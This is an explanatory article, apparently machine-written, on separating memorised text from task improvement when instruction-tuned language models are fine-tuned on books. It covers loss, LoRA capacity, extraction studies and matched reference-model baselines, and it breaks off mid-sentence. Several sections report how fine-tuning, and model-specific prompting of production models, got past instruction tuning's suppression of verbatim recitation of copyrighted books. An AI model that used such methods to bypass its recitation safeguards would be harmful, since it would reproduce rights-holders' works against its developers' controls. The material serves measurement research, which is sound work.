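# How to tell memorised text from better task performance after fine-tuning an instruction-tuned language model on books

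## What fine-tuning on a book can change in a model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, then usually train it again to follow requests and hold a conversation. This second stage produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind ChatGPT. People can then fine-tune this model, which means training it further on a smaller body of text they choose, such as a book. Afterwards the model may be able to reproduce passages of the book, and it may also be better at some task, such as answering questions about stories. Either change can happen without the other, and a careless test will not distinguish them.

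### Tokens, probability and loss

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a novel of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, for which the most probable token after "once upon a" is very likely "time". To generate text, a program picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The program can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, which is called sampling.

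The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. If the four tokens of a phrase have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, their product is 0.09, so the model would produce the phrase in about nine samples out of a hundred. For long passages these products become too small to work with, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The log-probability of this phrase is ln 0.09, or about −2.41. The loss on a token is its log-probability with the sign reversed, which is 0.105 for the token at 0.9 and 1.386 for the token at 0.25. The average loss over the phrase is 0.60. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, here about 1.83. It is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty at each step.

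Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss on the training text. The loss falls as the text becomes more probable to the model, which can happen because the weights come to encode particular sentences or because the model gets better at predicting prose of that kind. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) separated the two by training on sequences of random tokens. These have no grammar or style to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memorisation. With a real book, either effect can lower the loss, so a tester has to compare the book with similar text that the model never saw.

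Average loss is also a poor guide to whether a model can recite a text. In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained models to reproduce long texts and found many cases where the average loss and the share of correct tokens were both close to zero. Under greedy decoding, a token with a probability above 0.5 (a loss below 0.693) is certain to be chosen, because no other token can have a higher probability. If the correct token's probability is below 0.5, the model may choose a wrong token and then continue from the wrong text. In one set of runs, a single position accounted for 28% of all failures. Exact recitation is even less likely with sampling. If fifty tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the average loss is only 0.105, but the chance of sampling all fifty correctly is about 0.5%.

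### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, teaches the model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good responses, and often on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Cooper and Grimmelmann list training on these judgements separately, as alignment, and note that the order of the stages varies. An instruction-tuned model has therefore already been through this training before anyone fine-tunes it on a book, and its pretraining text may have included that book.

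Fine-tuning can change every weight in the model (full fine-tuning) or only a small addition to it. The usual small addition is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* and which *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes as the standard way to fine-tune large models. The original weights stay frozen. Beside each chosen weight matrix W, training fits two thin matrices, B and A, and the model runs with

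W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where r, the rank, is a small number and α is a fixed scale. If W has d_in columns and d_out rows, the adapter adds r(d_in + d_out) trainable numbers. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights; a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, which is less than 1% as many.

A LoRA adapter is small, but it can hold a book. Tan and colleagues measured between 2 and 3.4 bits of storage per trainable parameter in LoRA adapters on a very small model, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning of the same model. They estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 10 megabytes of incompressible data. The plain text of a 100,000-word novel takes up around 0.6 megabytes, and ordinary prose compresses well. The estimate extrapolates from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, but the margin is wide. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without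 Regret* is consistent with this. It found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets and fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, report a result that seems to contradict this. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, drew 1,000 samples from each model and ran plagiarism-detection software on the output. When each training document was repeated twenty times, the software flagged more than half of the samples from a fully fine-tuned model as paraphrases of training text. The rate for LoRA stayed near zero. Some of this gap may come from the design of the experiment, so the result does not establish that adapters retain no text. Wang and Li let the models generate freely from a start marker, which is a much weaker test than supplying the opening of a passage. They also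 used one learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) for both methods, whereas Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning. And they describe adapters on the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different positions in the text, where Tan and colleagues measured the least storage for a given number of parameters. Still, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

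### How a book becomes training data

The simplest format is running text. The trainer cuts the book into stretches of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens and computes the loss on the model's prediction of every token. Researchers call this continued pretraining because the objective is the same as in pretraining.

Chat models usually train on pairs of request and response, with the loss computed on the response alone. A book can be put into this form by pairing each passage with a summary of it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes how this works in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper on recovering books from commercial models. The book is split into excerpts of roughly 300 to 500 words, and GPT-4o writes a plot summary about half as long as each excerpt, keeping the events in order. The request contains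 the summary and an instruction to write it up at the excerpt's full length in the author's style. In Cooper's made-up example, a man puts out two cups in a cold kitchen and waits for the kettle while it rains, and the summary includes the kitchen, the cups, the kettle and the rain. The model still trains to produce the passage, as it would on running text, but much of the passage's wording is now in the prompt, so a close match in the output may come as much from the summary as from the weights.

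Question-and-answer pairs are further from the book's prose. For example, the request might be "Who bought the keeper's boat?" and the response "Orrin", so the training data may not contain any of the author's sentences. A model fine-tuned only on such pairs has little opportunity to memorise passages, even if it learns many facts. If it can't recite the book, that is almost no evidence about whether the same model could recite it after training on the text.

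### Four things that may have changed

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms of memorisation, which are among the possible results of fine-tuning on a book. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "On the ninth of March the keeper's daughter sold the boat to a man named Orrin." In verbatim memorisation, the model outputs the exact sentence when given its opening words. In factual memorisation, it can supply the name Orrin in answer to a question worded quite differently from the sentence. In stylistic memorisation, it picks up the novel's style but not the content, so it starts to open scenes with a date and leave characters unnamed in unrelated stories.

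The fourth result is higher task accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of items answered correctly on a test that does not ask for the training text itself, such as comprehension questions about stories the model has never seen. A quiz about the plot of the training book is a borderline case. Learning that Orrin bought the boat will raise the model's score on that quiz, and the gain is real, but it does not show that the model has become better at questions about other novels. The model can also make this gain without storing any sentence word for word.

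Most of the legal argument has been about verbatim copying, and Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their definitions for lawyers as much as for engineers. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data. Regurgitation is when the model generates such a copy, whatever the user intended. Extraction is narrower, because the user prompts the model in order to get the copy. A user who asks for dinner ideas and receives three paragraphs of a published cookbook has seen regurgitation, while one who types in the cookbook's first line to see whether the rest follows is attempting extraction. On this account, memorisation is a property the model acquires in training, whether or not anyone ever prompts it to produce the text.

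The distinction matters for measurement because a failed attempt to extract a text shows only that this prompt did not work. A long, near-exact copy in the output does show that the model memorised the text, provided the text was not in the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, told an instruction-tuned model to repeat 3,000 sequences from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it. The model repeated both sets at equal rates, so its success on the training sequences was not evidence of memorisation. Parametric recall means producing a text or fact from the weights when the prompt does not contain it, and in-context recall means producing one that the prompt does contain.

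Retention is the property to measure for fine-tuning. A model retains a passage if it can reproduce the passage, or gives it a much higher probability, because the passage was in the fine-tuning text.

### Retention and task gain are separate outcomes

Crossing retention with task accuracy gives four possible outcomes. The examples here are invented.

| | Task accuracy unchanged | Task accuracy higher |
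|---|---|---|
| **No retention** | A model goes through a novel once, at a very low learning rate. It cannot continue the novel's paragraphs, and its score on comprehension questions stays where it was. | A model trains on questions and answers about many short stories. It answers questions about new stories more accurately and cannot recite the old ones. |
| **Retention** | A model goes through one novel thirty times. It recites whole pages and answers comprehension questions no better than before. | A model trains on a veterinary handbook and on practice cases. It recites paragraphs of the handbook and also diagnoses more new cases correctly. |

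The veterinary model is the most likely to mislead. It recites paragraphs and its diagnoses improved, but these results don't show that memorising the paragraphs caused the improvement, which may have come entirely from the practice cases.

Tan and colleagues found that two training methods brought a model to about the same accuracy but stored different amounts of information about the training examples. They trained the same kind of adapter with each method on the same 2,000 three-digit additions. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on the correct answers, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, sampled answers from the model and rewarded the correct ones. The model got 77% of unseen additions right before this training and about 94% after either method. To measure storage, Tan and colleagues compared how well each adapter predicted its own training answers and comparable unseen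 ones, then subtracted the gap they found in adapters trained on other additions. By that measure, supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its examples and GRPO stored about 57.

These are tiny amounts, a tenth of a bit per example or less. The methods differed much more on a second task, where the model had to read an answer out of a record in the prompt and the researchers had planted secret codes in the training data. Both methods reached 100% on unseen records, but supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none. This was one small model on synthetic tasks, but it shows that two models with identical scores can store very different amounts of their training data.

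### Who needs to know

Rights-holders care mainly about retention, and a model's improvement at answering questions does not show whether it holds a copy. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits that allege that generative AI infringes copyright. Two European courts recently reached different conclusions on whether a model itself contains a copy of the works it was trained on. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copyrighted song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not a copy of the photographs in its training set. Cooper reports that prospective plaintiffs have asked him about memorisation research they hope to cite. However, *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that proving a model memorised a text does not by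 itself prove copying under copyright law.

A test for word-for-word reproduction can miss disclosures of personal details. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) gives the example of a training sentence that states John Smith's phone number. The model could disclose the number by linking it to him in a different sentence. A model can also memorise a detail that appears only a few times. In the experiment with planted secrets, each eight-digit identifier carried 26.4 bits. Tan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning stored 18.9 of those bits when an identifier appeared four times in the training set and the model went through the set three times.

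Developers usually want to know whether the training improved task accuracy enough to justify its cost. During training, they see the loss on the book, which falls whether the model is memorising the text or learning something it can use elsewhere. A developer who checks only this loss, or whether the model can quote the book, has not yet tested task accuracy.

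## Finding out what the model knew before fine-tuning

If a model writes something unrelated when asked for a page of a published book before fine-tuning, then recites the page afterwards, it is often wrong to conclude that fine-tuning taught it the page. The model may have memorised the page in pretraining, and instruction tuning may then have trained it to answer with fresh prose instead of continuing the text. Fine-tuning would only have had to change how the model responds. Scores from before and after fine-tuning look the same whether it stored the page or made an existing memory easier to reach.

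Researchers can check whether a model had memorised a book before fine-tuning by fine-tuning it on other books and then testing it on that one. If the model begins to reproduce long passages of the test book, those passages must already have been in its weights.

### Reciting books outside the fine-tuning data

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They chose 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors and tested each model only on books left out of its fine-tuning data. They trained the models to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of the test books and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt. The main score was coverage, defined as the share of a book's words that lie inside matching runs of at least five words, excluding runs that also appear in the prompt.

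Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage averaged 7.36%, and it copied at most 26 consecutive words in a single output. For 30 of the books, the three models were fine-tuned on other works by the same author, and their average coverage rose to 35.24%. For the other 51 books, by 32 different authors, the models were fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels, and average coverage was 48.54%. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reached 91.88% coverage on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and produced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*.

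Average coverage was higher after training on Murakami's novels than after training on an author's own, but the two averages come from different books, and the books tested after training on Murakami include many more bestsellers. Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing the same books after training on Murakami and after training on another, randomly chosen author. Coverage differed by only about 3% on average, with a correlation of 0.98. How much a model recited depended mostly on the book being tested, and hardly at all on which author it was fine-tuned on.

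Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned on two kinds of text that raise no copyright problem, and tested the results on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. They extracted about as much of the book after training on Virginia Woolf's novels as after training on Murakami's. They extracted far less after training on short stories written by a GPT model, although they used as many examples as in the Murakami training. The table gives coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* and the longest run in a single output.

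| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3%, 18 words | – | – |
| Synthetic stories | 19.4%, 18 words | 28.2%, 64 words | 20.3%, 90 words |
| Murakami's novels | 72.3%, 425 words | 70.8%, 326 words | 50.6%, 244 words |

### What the controls leave open

Liu and colleagues conclude that expanding summaries is not enough to cause recitation, and that the fine-tuning text has to overlap with the pretraining data. But unlike the synthetic stories, Woolf's novels were probably in the pretraining data and are also literary prose by a human writer. Cooper suggests that training on real literary prose could make a model better at turning a detailed summary back into wording like the book's, which would raise coverage even if the model had no memory of the book. Fine-tuning on unpublished novels by human writers would help separate the two explanations.

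The synthetic-story scores are also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe them as near-zero extraction, but Cooper objects that 19.4% cannot count as near zero in a control and as evidence of memorising a fifth of a book in the main experiment. GPT-4o's longest run stayed at 18 words, so its extra coverage probably came from short matches. Gemini and DeepSeek produced runs of 64 and 90 words, which are much too long to be chance. But the book-by-book results compare all three models with GPT-4o's starting score, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning on the synthetic stories led to those runs or Gemini and DeepSeek would have produced them anyway.

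Some short matches are accidental, and in an appendix Liu and colleagues estimate how many. Scoring the text of one book against an unrelated book gave an average of 0.90%. Scoring the fine-tuned models' outputs for one book against an unrelated book gave 11.10%, presumably because a hundred outputs per excerpt allow many more chance matches. GPT-4o scored 7.36% before fine-tuning, which is below 11.10% and so, by this standard, is not evidence of memorisation. Its score was lower even though it was working from summaries of the right book. This suggests that fine-tuning adds a few points to the score on any book, perhaps because the model starts to write more like a published novelist.

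Neither estimate accounts for short matches that a model puts together from the names and wording in a summary, because summaries of an unrelated book do not contain those names and wording. As a control, Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on books published after the model's training data ends, using summaries of those books. Liu and colleagues instead checked whether models recited more when the summary shared more wording with the passage, and found almost no correlation (at most 0.08 in either direction). But they measured recitation by the longest match for each excerpt, so this result is weak evidence about matches of five or six words.

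Two of Gemini's results show that similar coverage scores can conceal large differences in verbatim copying. After fine-tuning, its outputs covered 41.02% of Ali Hazelwood's *The Love Hypothesis*, with no run longer than 22 words. They covered 44.87% of Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*, with one run of 400 words and 147 runs of more than 20. The Didion result is clear evidence of memorisation, but much of the Hazelwood score could come from chance matches and rearranged summary text.

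The long runs show that the models had memorised substantial passages before this fine-tuning. Cooper accepts that a model could not plausibly produce a 200-word verbatim run from a summary. Many of the runs also came from a part of the book that the prompt did not describe. In one test, DeepSeek received a summary of a scene in *The Remains of the Day* in which the narrator, a butler, debates the meaning of dignity with a colleague. It output about 150 consecutive words from a later passage on what makes a butler great. Of GPT-4o's runs longer than 20 words, 39.9% matched an excerpt other than the one the prompt described. The fine-tuning made the memorised passages easier to extract, but it remains uncertain how much of each coverage score comes from this earlier memory.

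### Comparing the base model with the instruction-tuned model

A more direct check is to test the base model, meaning the model after pretraining but before instruction tuning. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-4o, but Meta released both versions of its Llama 3.1 models. With the largest, Llama-3.1-405B, Liu and colleagues measured coverage as high as 92.0% in the base model, which produced up to 2,680 words of a book in one stretch. Coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5% in the instruction-tuned version, and fine-tuning raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. A tester who looked only at the instruction-tuned model would have seen a large gain without learning that the base model could already recite the text.

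Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, found the same pattern with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They gave the model 500 tokens from the book itself rather than a summary, had it write the next 30 by greedy decoding, and repeated this every 30 tokens through the book. They then compared each output with the real continuation using Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either, so identical texts score 1.

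The first nine books tested came from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright works. The base model's median similarity was above 0.4 for five of them and below 0.2 for the other four. For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* it was 1, so in at least half of the stretches the model produced the same set of tokens as the book, though not necessarily in the same order. The instruction-tuned model scored low on all nine.

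Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned both versions on 500 or 1,000 passages from 43 other Gutenberg books, each split into an opening and its continuation. After 500 passages, the instruction-tuned model's scores had risen on the five books that the base model could recite, reaching about 0.9 on *Alice*, but had not changed on the other four. The base model's scores did not improve, and if anything dipped slightly. We would expect these results if instruction tuning had suppressed recitation and the fine-tuning partly removed that suppression. If the training had made the models better at predicting old books in general, scores should also have risen for the base model and on the other four books.

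The fine-tuning also left most of the weights nearly unchanged. Ma and colleagues used a rank-16 LoRA adapter and calculated its effect on each original weight. About 14% of the weights changed by more than 1% of their value, and about 0.15% changed by more than 100%, mostly in the model's early layers. They infer that a few localised changes can bring the memorised text back. But 0.15% of 70 billion is around 100 million weights, and by Tan and colleagues' estimates an adapter of this rank could store a whole novel. The small share of changed weights is therefore weak evidence that the fine-tuning stored nothing new. Stronger evidence is that the test books were not in the fine-tuning data and that the base model could already recite them.

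### Why popular books are a poor choice

When Ma and colleagues extended the test to 32 books, they found a correlation of 0.5 between similarity and the number of ratings a book had on the review site Goodreads. *The Communist Manifesto* scored highest for similarity, at 0.95, followed by *Alice* at 0.91 and *Romeo and Juliet* at 0.76. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.704 between Goodreads ratings and coverage. Ratings probably reflect the number of copies online, since a popular book appears in pretraining data many times, both in whole and in quotation.

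This is awkward for testers, because famous books are the easiest to obtain and write questions about. An obscure book is safer, but the model may still have trained on it. Two of the low-scoring books in the Llama experiment, *Rosin the Beau* and *Science and Medieval Thought*, had been on Project Gutenberg before the model's training data ended. Ma and colleagues could not tell whether the model had never trained on them or had trained on them without memorising them.

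### Choosing a book and checking it

The best material for measuring retention is an unpublished manuscript, used with the writer's permission, or a book a person writes specially for the test. Text generated by a language model may be unusually easy for the model being tested to predict, so it could assign the passages high probabilities before fine-tuning without having memorised them.

A book published after the model's cutoff is the next choice, but its text may still have been in the training data. Ma and colleagues counted five of their 32 books as post-cutoff because Project Gutenberg had added them after December 2023. These were older books, and scans or transcriptions could have been online elsewhere for years. The models' low scores on them are consistent with their absence from the training data, but the date Project Gutenberg added them doesn't establish it. Even a new book can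 contain text that was available before the cutoff. A story collection may reprint magazine pieces, a novelist may have posted early chapters, and a publisher may have released an extract months before the book. A developer's announced cutoff may also apply only to pretraining, with instruction tuning on more recent text.

The tester should therefore search online for distinctive sentences from every chapter, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the 50 longest runs that their models had produced from each book. On average, 61% of the runs had no exact match, but this fell to 26% when they ignored case and punctuation. Finding no match is some evidence that the text was never online, but not proof. The search missed one passage from *The Hunger Games* because of small differences such as curly and straight quotation marks,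 and a passage from *Divergent* that was on a website because other material on the page interrupted the text.

Reviews and plot summaries rarely contain enough of a book's wording to help a model recite it, but they can teach the model who the characters are and how the story ends. A model trained on them may answer questions about the plot without having been trained on any of the book. Even an unpublished novel may quote a psalm or a song that the model has already memorised, and the tester should mark these lines and score them separately.

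### Recording where each passage starts

Before fine-tuning, the tester runs the same passages through the base model and the instruction-tuned model, then reuses the same prompts and decoding settings in the test afterwards. The base model needs only the opening of each passage, with no request around it. The instruction-tuned model should get the opening both as plain text and inside a chat request, because the chat format may itself lower the score. If no base model is available, there is no good substitute, and an unpublished book becomes much more important.

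A low starting score sets only a minimum for what the model has memorised. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that the amount of text extracted from GPT-4.1 depended heavily on the prompting strategy. It also reports extracting near-verbatim copies of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a method suited to that model. It helps to record each passage's log-probability alongside the output, if the provider makes it available, because the model may give a passage an unusually high probability and still not produce it.

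Empty outputs need to be recorded separately from zero scores. Liu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned no text for books such as *Twilight* and *Sapiens*, along with a code that gave recitation as the reason. Scoring these outputs as zero would make the model appear to know nothing of the books it was most likely to be reciting.

A model can score above zero on similarity without having seen the book. Ma and colleagues also had the Llama models write at book length, feeding each output back in as the next prompt. On two of the post-cutoff books, the instruction-tuned model scored higher than either base model. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the model to newer text or brought out something it had memorised. A simpler possibility is that the instruction-tuned model repeated itself less. Over a whole book, Jaccard similarity depends heavily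 on shared vocabulary, so a model that keeps writing varied English will score higher than one that gets stuck repeating itself, even if neither has seen the book.

Each passage should have its own starting score, because an average of 2% over a hundred passages could mean that the model reproduces two of them perfectly and nothing from the rest. The invented scores below show how a passage's starting score changes the interpretation of results that look similar. Each score is the number of tokens, out of 50, that a model reproduces before its first mistake. The fine-tuning data includes all four passages.

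| Passage | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | After fine-tuning | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page of a bestseller | 50 | 2 | 49 | The model memorised it in pretraining, and fine-tuning made it extractable again. |
| Page of an unpublished novel | 1 | 2 | 47 | The model memorised it in fine-tuning. |
| Psalm in the unpublished novel | 50 | 50 | 50 | The model could recite it all along. |
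| Page of a little-known published novel | 14 | 3 | 48 | The model probably knew part of it. These scores do not show how much fine-tuning added. |

Without the base-model column, the bestseller and the unpublished novel would look almost exactly alike.

### What a famous book can still show

Sometimes the tester needs to examine a famous book, for instance when its publisher is suing. If the fine-tuned model produces several hundred consecutive words of the book that were not in the prompt, it has memorised them, whether in pretraining or in fine-tuning. If the model produced no such passage before fine-tuning, the tester can also conclude that fine-tuning made the text easier to extract. This finding is useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and relies on instruction tuning to prevent recitation.

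If a fine-tuned model can recite a book, that does not show it learned the text in fine-tuning, because it may have memorised the text in pretraining. To estimate how much fine-tuning on the book added, the tester needs a reference model, which is a copy of the same original model fine-tuned in the same way on other books. Suppose a model recites 2 of 100 passages from a famous book before being fine-tuned on it and 90 afterwards. The increase is 88 passages, but if the reference model recites 60 without being fine-tuned on the book, then fine-tuning on the book itself accounts for only about 30.

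Even this comparison is not very informative when the model already knows the book very well. If the reference model can recite 95 out of 100 passages, training on the book can add at most five. Log-probabilities help a little, because they can keep rising after the model has learned to recite a passage. The most informative passages are those that neither the base model nor the reference model can continue, and the most famous books may have very few of them.

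## Building a matched baseline

A reference model estimates the score a fine-tuned model would have had on a passage if only that passage had been left out of its training. If the reference is poorly chosen, the difference between the two scores can reflect other things, such as a general improvement at predicting fiction, or the fact that one book is easier to predict than another.

### Two novels, two models

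The following experiment and its figures are invented. A novelist lends a tester two unpublished novels, A and B, which are similar in length, genre and period and share no characters. The tester fine-tunes one copy of an instruction-tuned model on A (model A) and another copy on B (model B), using plain running text and the same settings and number of training steps for both. The tester then calculates the average log-probability per token of each novel under model A, model B and the original model.

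| Invented figures | Untouched model | Model trained on the other novel | Model trained on this novel | Gain over the untouched model | Gain over the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of novel A | −2.70 | −2.30 (model B) | −0.60 (model A) | 2.10 | 1.70 |
| Text of novel B | −2.80 | −2.40 (model A) | −0.70 (model B) | 2.10 | 1.70 |

Compared with the untouched model, model A has gained 2.10 on the text of novel A, and model B has gained 0.40 without training on any of that text. Model B has probably adapted to this novelist's style, to fiction in general, and to continuing a text instead of replying to a request. Model A will have adapted in much the same way, so about 0.40 of its gain is general adaptation and the other 1.70 comes from training on novel A in particular. The gains are differences in mean natural-log probability per token, so 1.70 means that model A gives the novel's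 tokens about 5.5 times the probability that model B gives them, taking the geometric mean. Against the untouched model, the factor would be 8.2.

With the roles reversed, the gain on novel B is also 1.70. Averaging the two gains cancels chance differences in how well the two models predict fiction in general. Suppose model A were 0.05 better than model B at all fiction only because of the order of its training text. The gain on novel A would look 0.05 too large and the gain on novel B 0.05 too small, so their average would still be right.

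### Counterfactual memorisation

The quantity that the tester is estimating has a formal definition. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a training document x as

mem(x) = E[M(T(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(T(S), x) | x ∉ S]

S is a random subset of the training documents, T(S) is the model that the training procedure T produces from S, and M is that model's score on x. E is the average over many random subsets and over chance differences between training runs. The first term is the average score on x among models trained on it, and the second is the average among models that were not.

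Zhang and colleagues scored each model by the share of tokens it predicted correctly when given the true text before each one. For each of three collections of about 2.1 million documents, they trained 400 models of 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from the other 300, so for every document they could subtract the second group's average score from the first's without training more models. Fewer models might have been enough, because the document rankings from separate groups of 96 already agreed closely.

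A simpler design would train two models on data that differ by a single document. Zhang and colleagues rejected it because chance differences between training runs would hide the effect of one document. It would also require a new pair of models for every document.

The counterfactual score is low for text that has close copies elsewhere in the collection, because leaving out one copy makes little difference when the model still trains on the others. In one dataset of news articles, two near-identical reports on stock options, made from the same template, scored about 0.036, while an old press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). A psalm quoted in a novel would also score close to zero, because every model can recite it. Like retention, the score measures only what training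 on this particular text added.

### Getting by with two models

Few testers can fine-tune a model 400 times. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, propose a version that needs two models, which they call Target Reference Advantage, or TRA. They split a collection at random into two equal halves and train a target model on one half and a reference model on the other, with the same architecture and procedure. For each token xₜ in a passage from the target's half,

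TRAₜ = log p_target(xₜ | earlier tokens) − log p_reference(xₜ | earlier tokens)

and the passage's TRA is the average over its tokens. Anything that both halves teach, such as grammar or the conventions of a genre, raises both probabilities and cancels out. The 1.70 in the invented experiment is the same calculation, with novels in place of random halves.

TRA from a single pair of models is an unbiased but noisy estimate of counterfactual memorisation, provided that log-probability is the score and the random subsets are halves of the collection. If a random split puts passage x in the target's half, the target has trained on a random half that contains x and the reference on a random half that does not. The target's score is therefore one draw from the first term of Zhang and colleagues' definition, and the reference's score is one draw from the second.

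Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also link TRA to the generalisation gap, which is a model's loss on new text minus its loss on its training text. TRA is the reference's loss on a passage minus the target's loss on it. The reference was not trained on the passage, and both models were trained by the same procedure on the same kind of data, so on average the reference's loss on the passage equals the loss the target would have on new text. Averaged over the target's training text, TRA therefore equals the target's generalisation gap. In the example with two novels, model A has a loss of 0.60 on its own novel and 2.40 on the other, a gap of 1.80. Model B's losses are 0.70 and 2.30, a gap of 1.60. The average gap is 1.70, the same as the average matched gain, because both calculations use the same four losses, paired differently.

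The formal result assumes that the documents are drawn independently from one source. Two novels are not, so the argument is only approximate for them, and it depends on A and B being similar enough that each can serve as new text for the model fine-tuned on the other.

Zhang and colleagues' objection to using a single pair still applies, but with less force. Each of their documents was one among two million, whereas a novel can be all of the fine-tuning text and the model may go through it many times, so the effect is much larger. Averaging over hundreds of passages also removes much of the noise specific to each passage, but not the noise that affects a whole model. The tester can't estimate that noise from a single pair, and has to repeat both fine-tunings with different random seeds. Three runs on each novel would give a rough range.

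The two runs also need the same starting model, learning rate, number of steps and way of cutting the text into stretches. If novel B were twice as long as novel A, ten passes through it would take twice as many steps, and model B would have adapted further. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a careful version of this matching for OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. Both training runs save a copy of the model every 1,000 steps, so two models at the same point in training can score each document.

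### Choosing the reference model's training text

The reference model's training text determines what counts as retention. Model B learned the novelist's style from novel B, so style mostly cancels out of the 1.70 difference. But model B did not learn the names of the characters in novel A, so some of the difference comes from model A having learned those names, which would help it predict any chapter of that novel.

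If the tester instead trained the target model on a random half of novel A's chapters and the reference model on the other half, both would learn the main characters' names. The difference between the models would then depend much more on the wording and events of particular chapters. A researcher studying word-for-word memorisation may prefer this split, though it usually gives a smaller difference. A publisher who wants to know what the model took from the book should compare whole novels.

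A reference model trained on a very different kind of text can be misleading. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) examined tests that decide whether a text was in a model's training data by comparing the model with a reference. It found these tests "highly fragile" when the reference's training text was not distributed like the target's. A reference trained on cookery books would have adapted to running text but not to dialogue or to this novelist's sentences, so the measured gain would include the target model's adaptation to both.

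### Weaker baselines

Often the tester has only one fine-tuned model, perhaps because someone else trained it. The tester can then only compare it with the same model before fine-tuning, on the same text, or compare its scores on different texts. The table ranks these baselines from strongest to weakest.

| Baseline | What it holds constant | What it fails to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen chapters of the same book, held out of training | Model, author, period, most characters | Chance differences in how hard the chapters are to predict |
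| The untouched model on the same passage | The text | General adaptation to the author, to fiction and to the format |
| Another book by the same author | Model, author | Differences in difficulty, subject and names, and in what the model knew beforehand |
| A book from a different genre or period | Model | All of these, and differences in vocabulary, spelling and formatting |

Held-out chapters are the best baseline only if they are chosen at random. If the tester holds out the last five chapters, they may have new characters and a different pace, and the model could score lower on them for that reason alone. Even with a random choice, training on the other chapters gives the model information about the characters, which raises its scores on the held-out chapters too. The difference between its scores on the trained and held-out chapters therefore leaves out what it learned about the book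 as a whole, which a publisher might want to count.

With the untouched model as the baseline, both tests use the same passage, so its difficulty cancels. But this baseline doesn't remove the effect of general adaptation, which is less than a fifth of the total in the invented experiment. That share would be much larger after a light fine-tuning that left little retention. In the extreme case, Model B gains 0.40 over the untouched model on a novel it never trained on, and a tester with no other baseline might call that retention. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they built a training penalty on TRA and tried several reference models. The untouched base model was the worst, because it discounts only what any language model would predict. A larger untouched model helped only a little.

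Comparing two books under one model introduces errors that can go in either direction. Model A's scores are −0.60 on novel A and −2.40 on novel B, a difference of 1.80. But the untouched model already found novel A easier by 0.10. Subtracting that leaves 1.70, the same as the matched gain. In full, the calculation is

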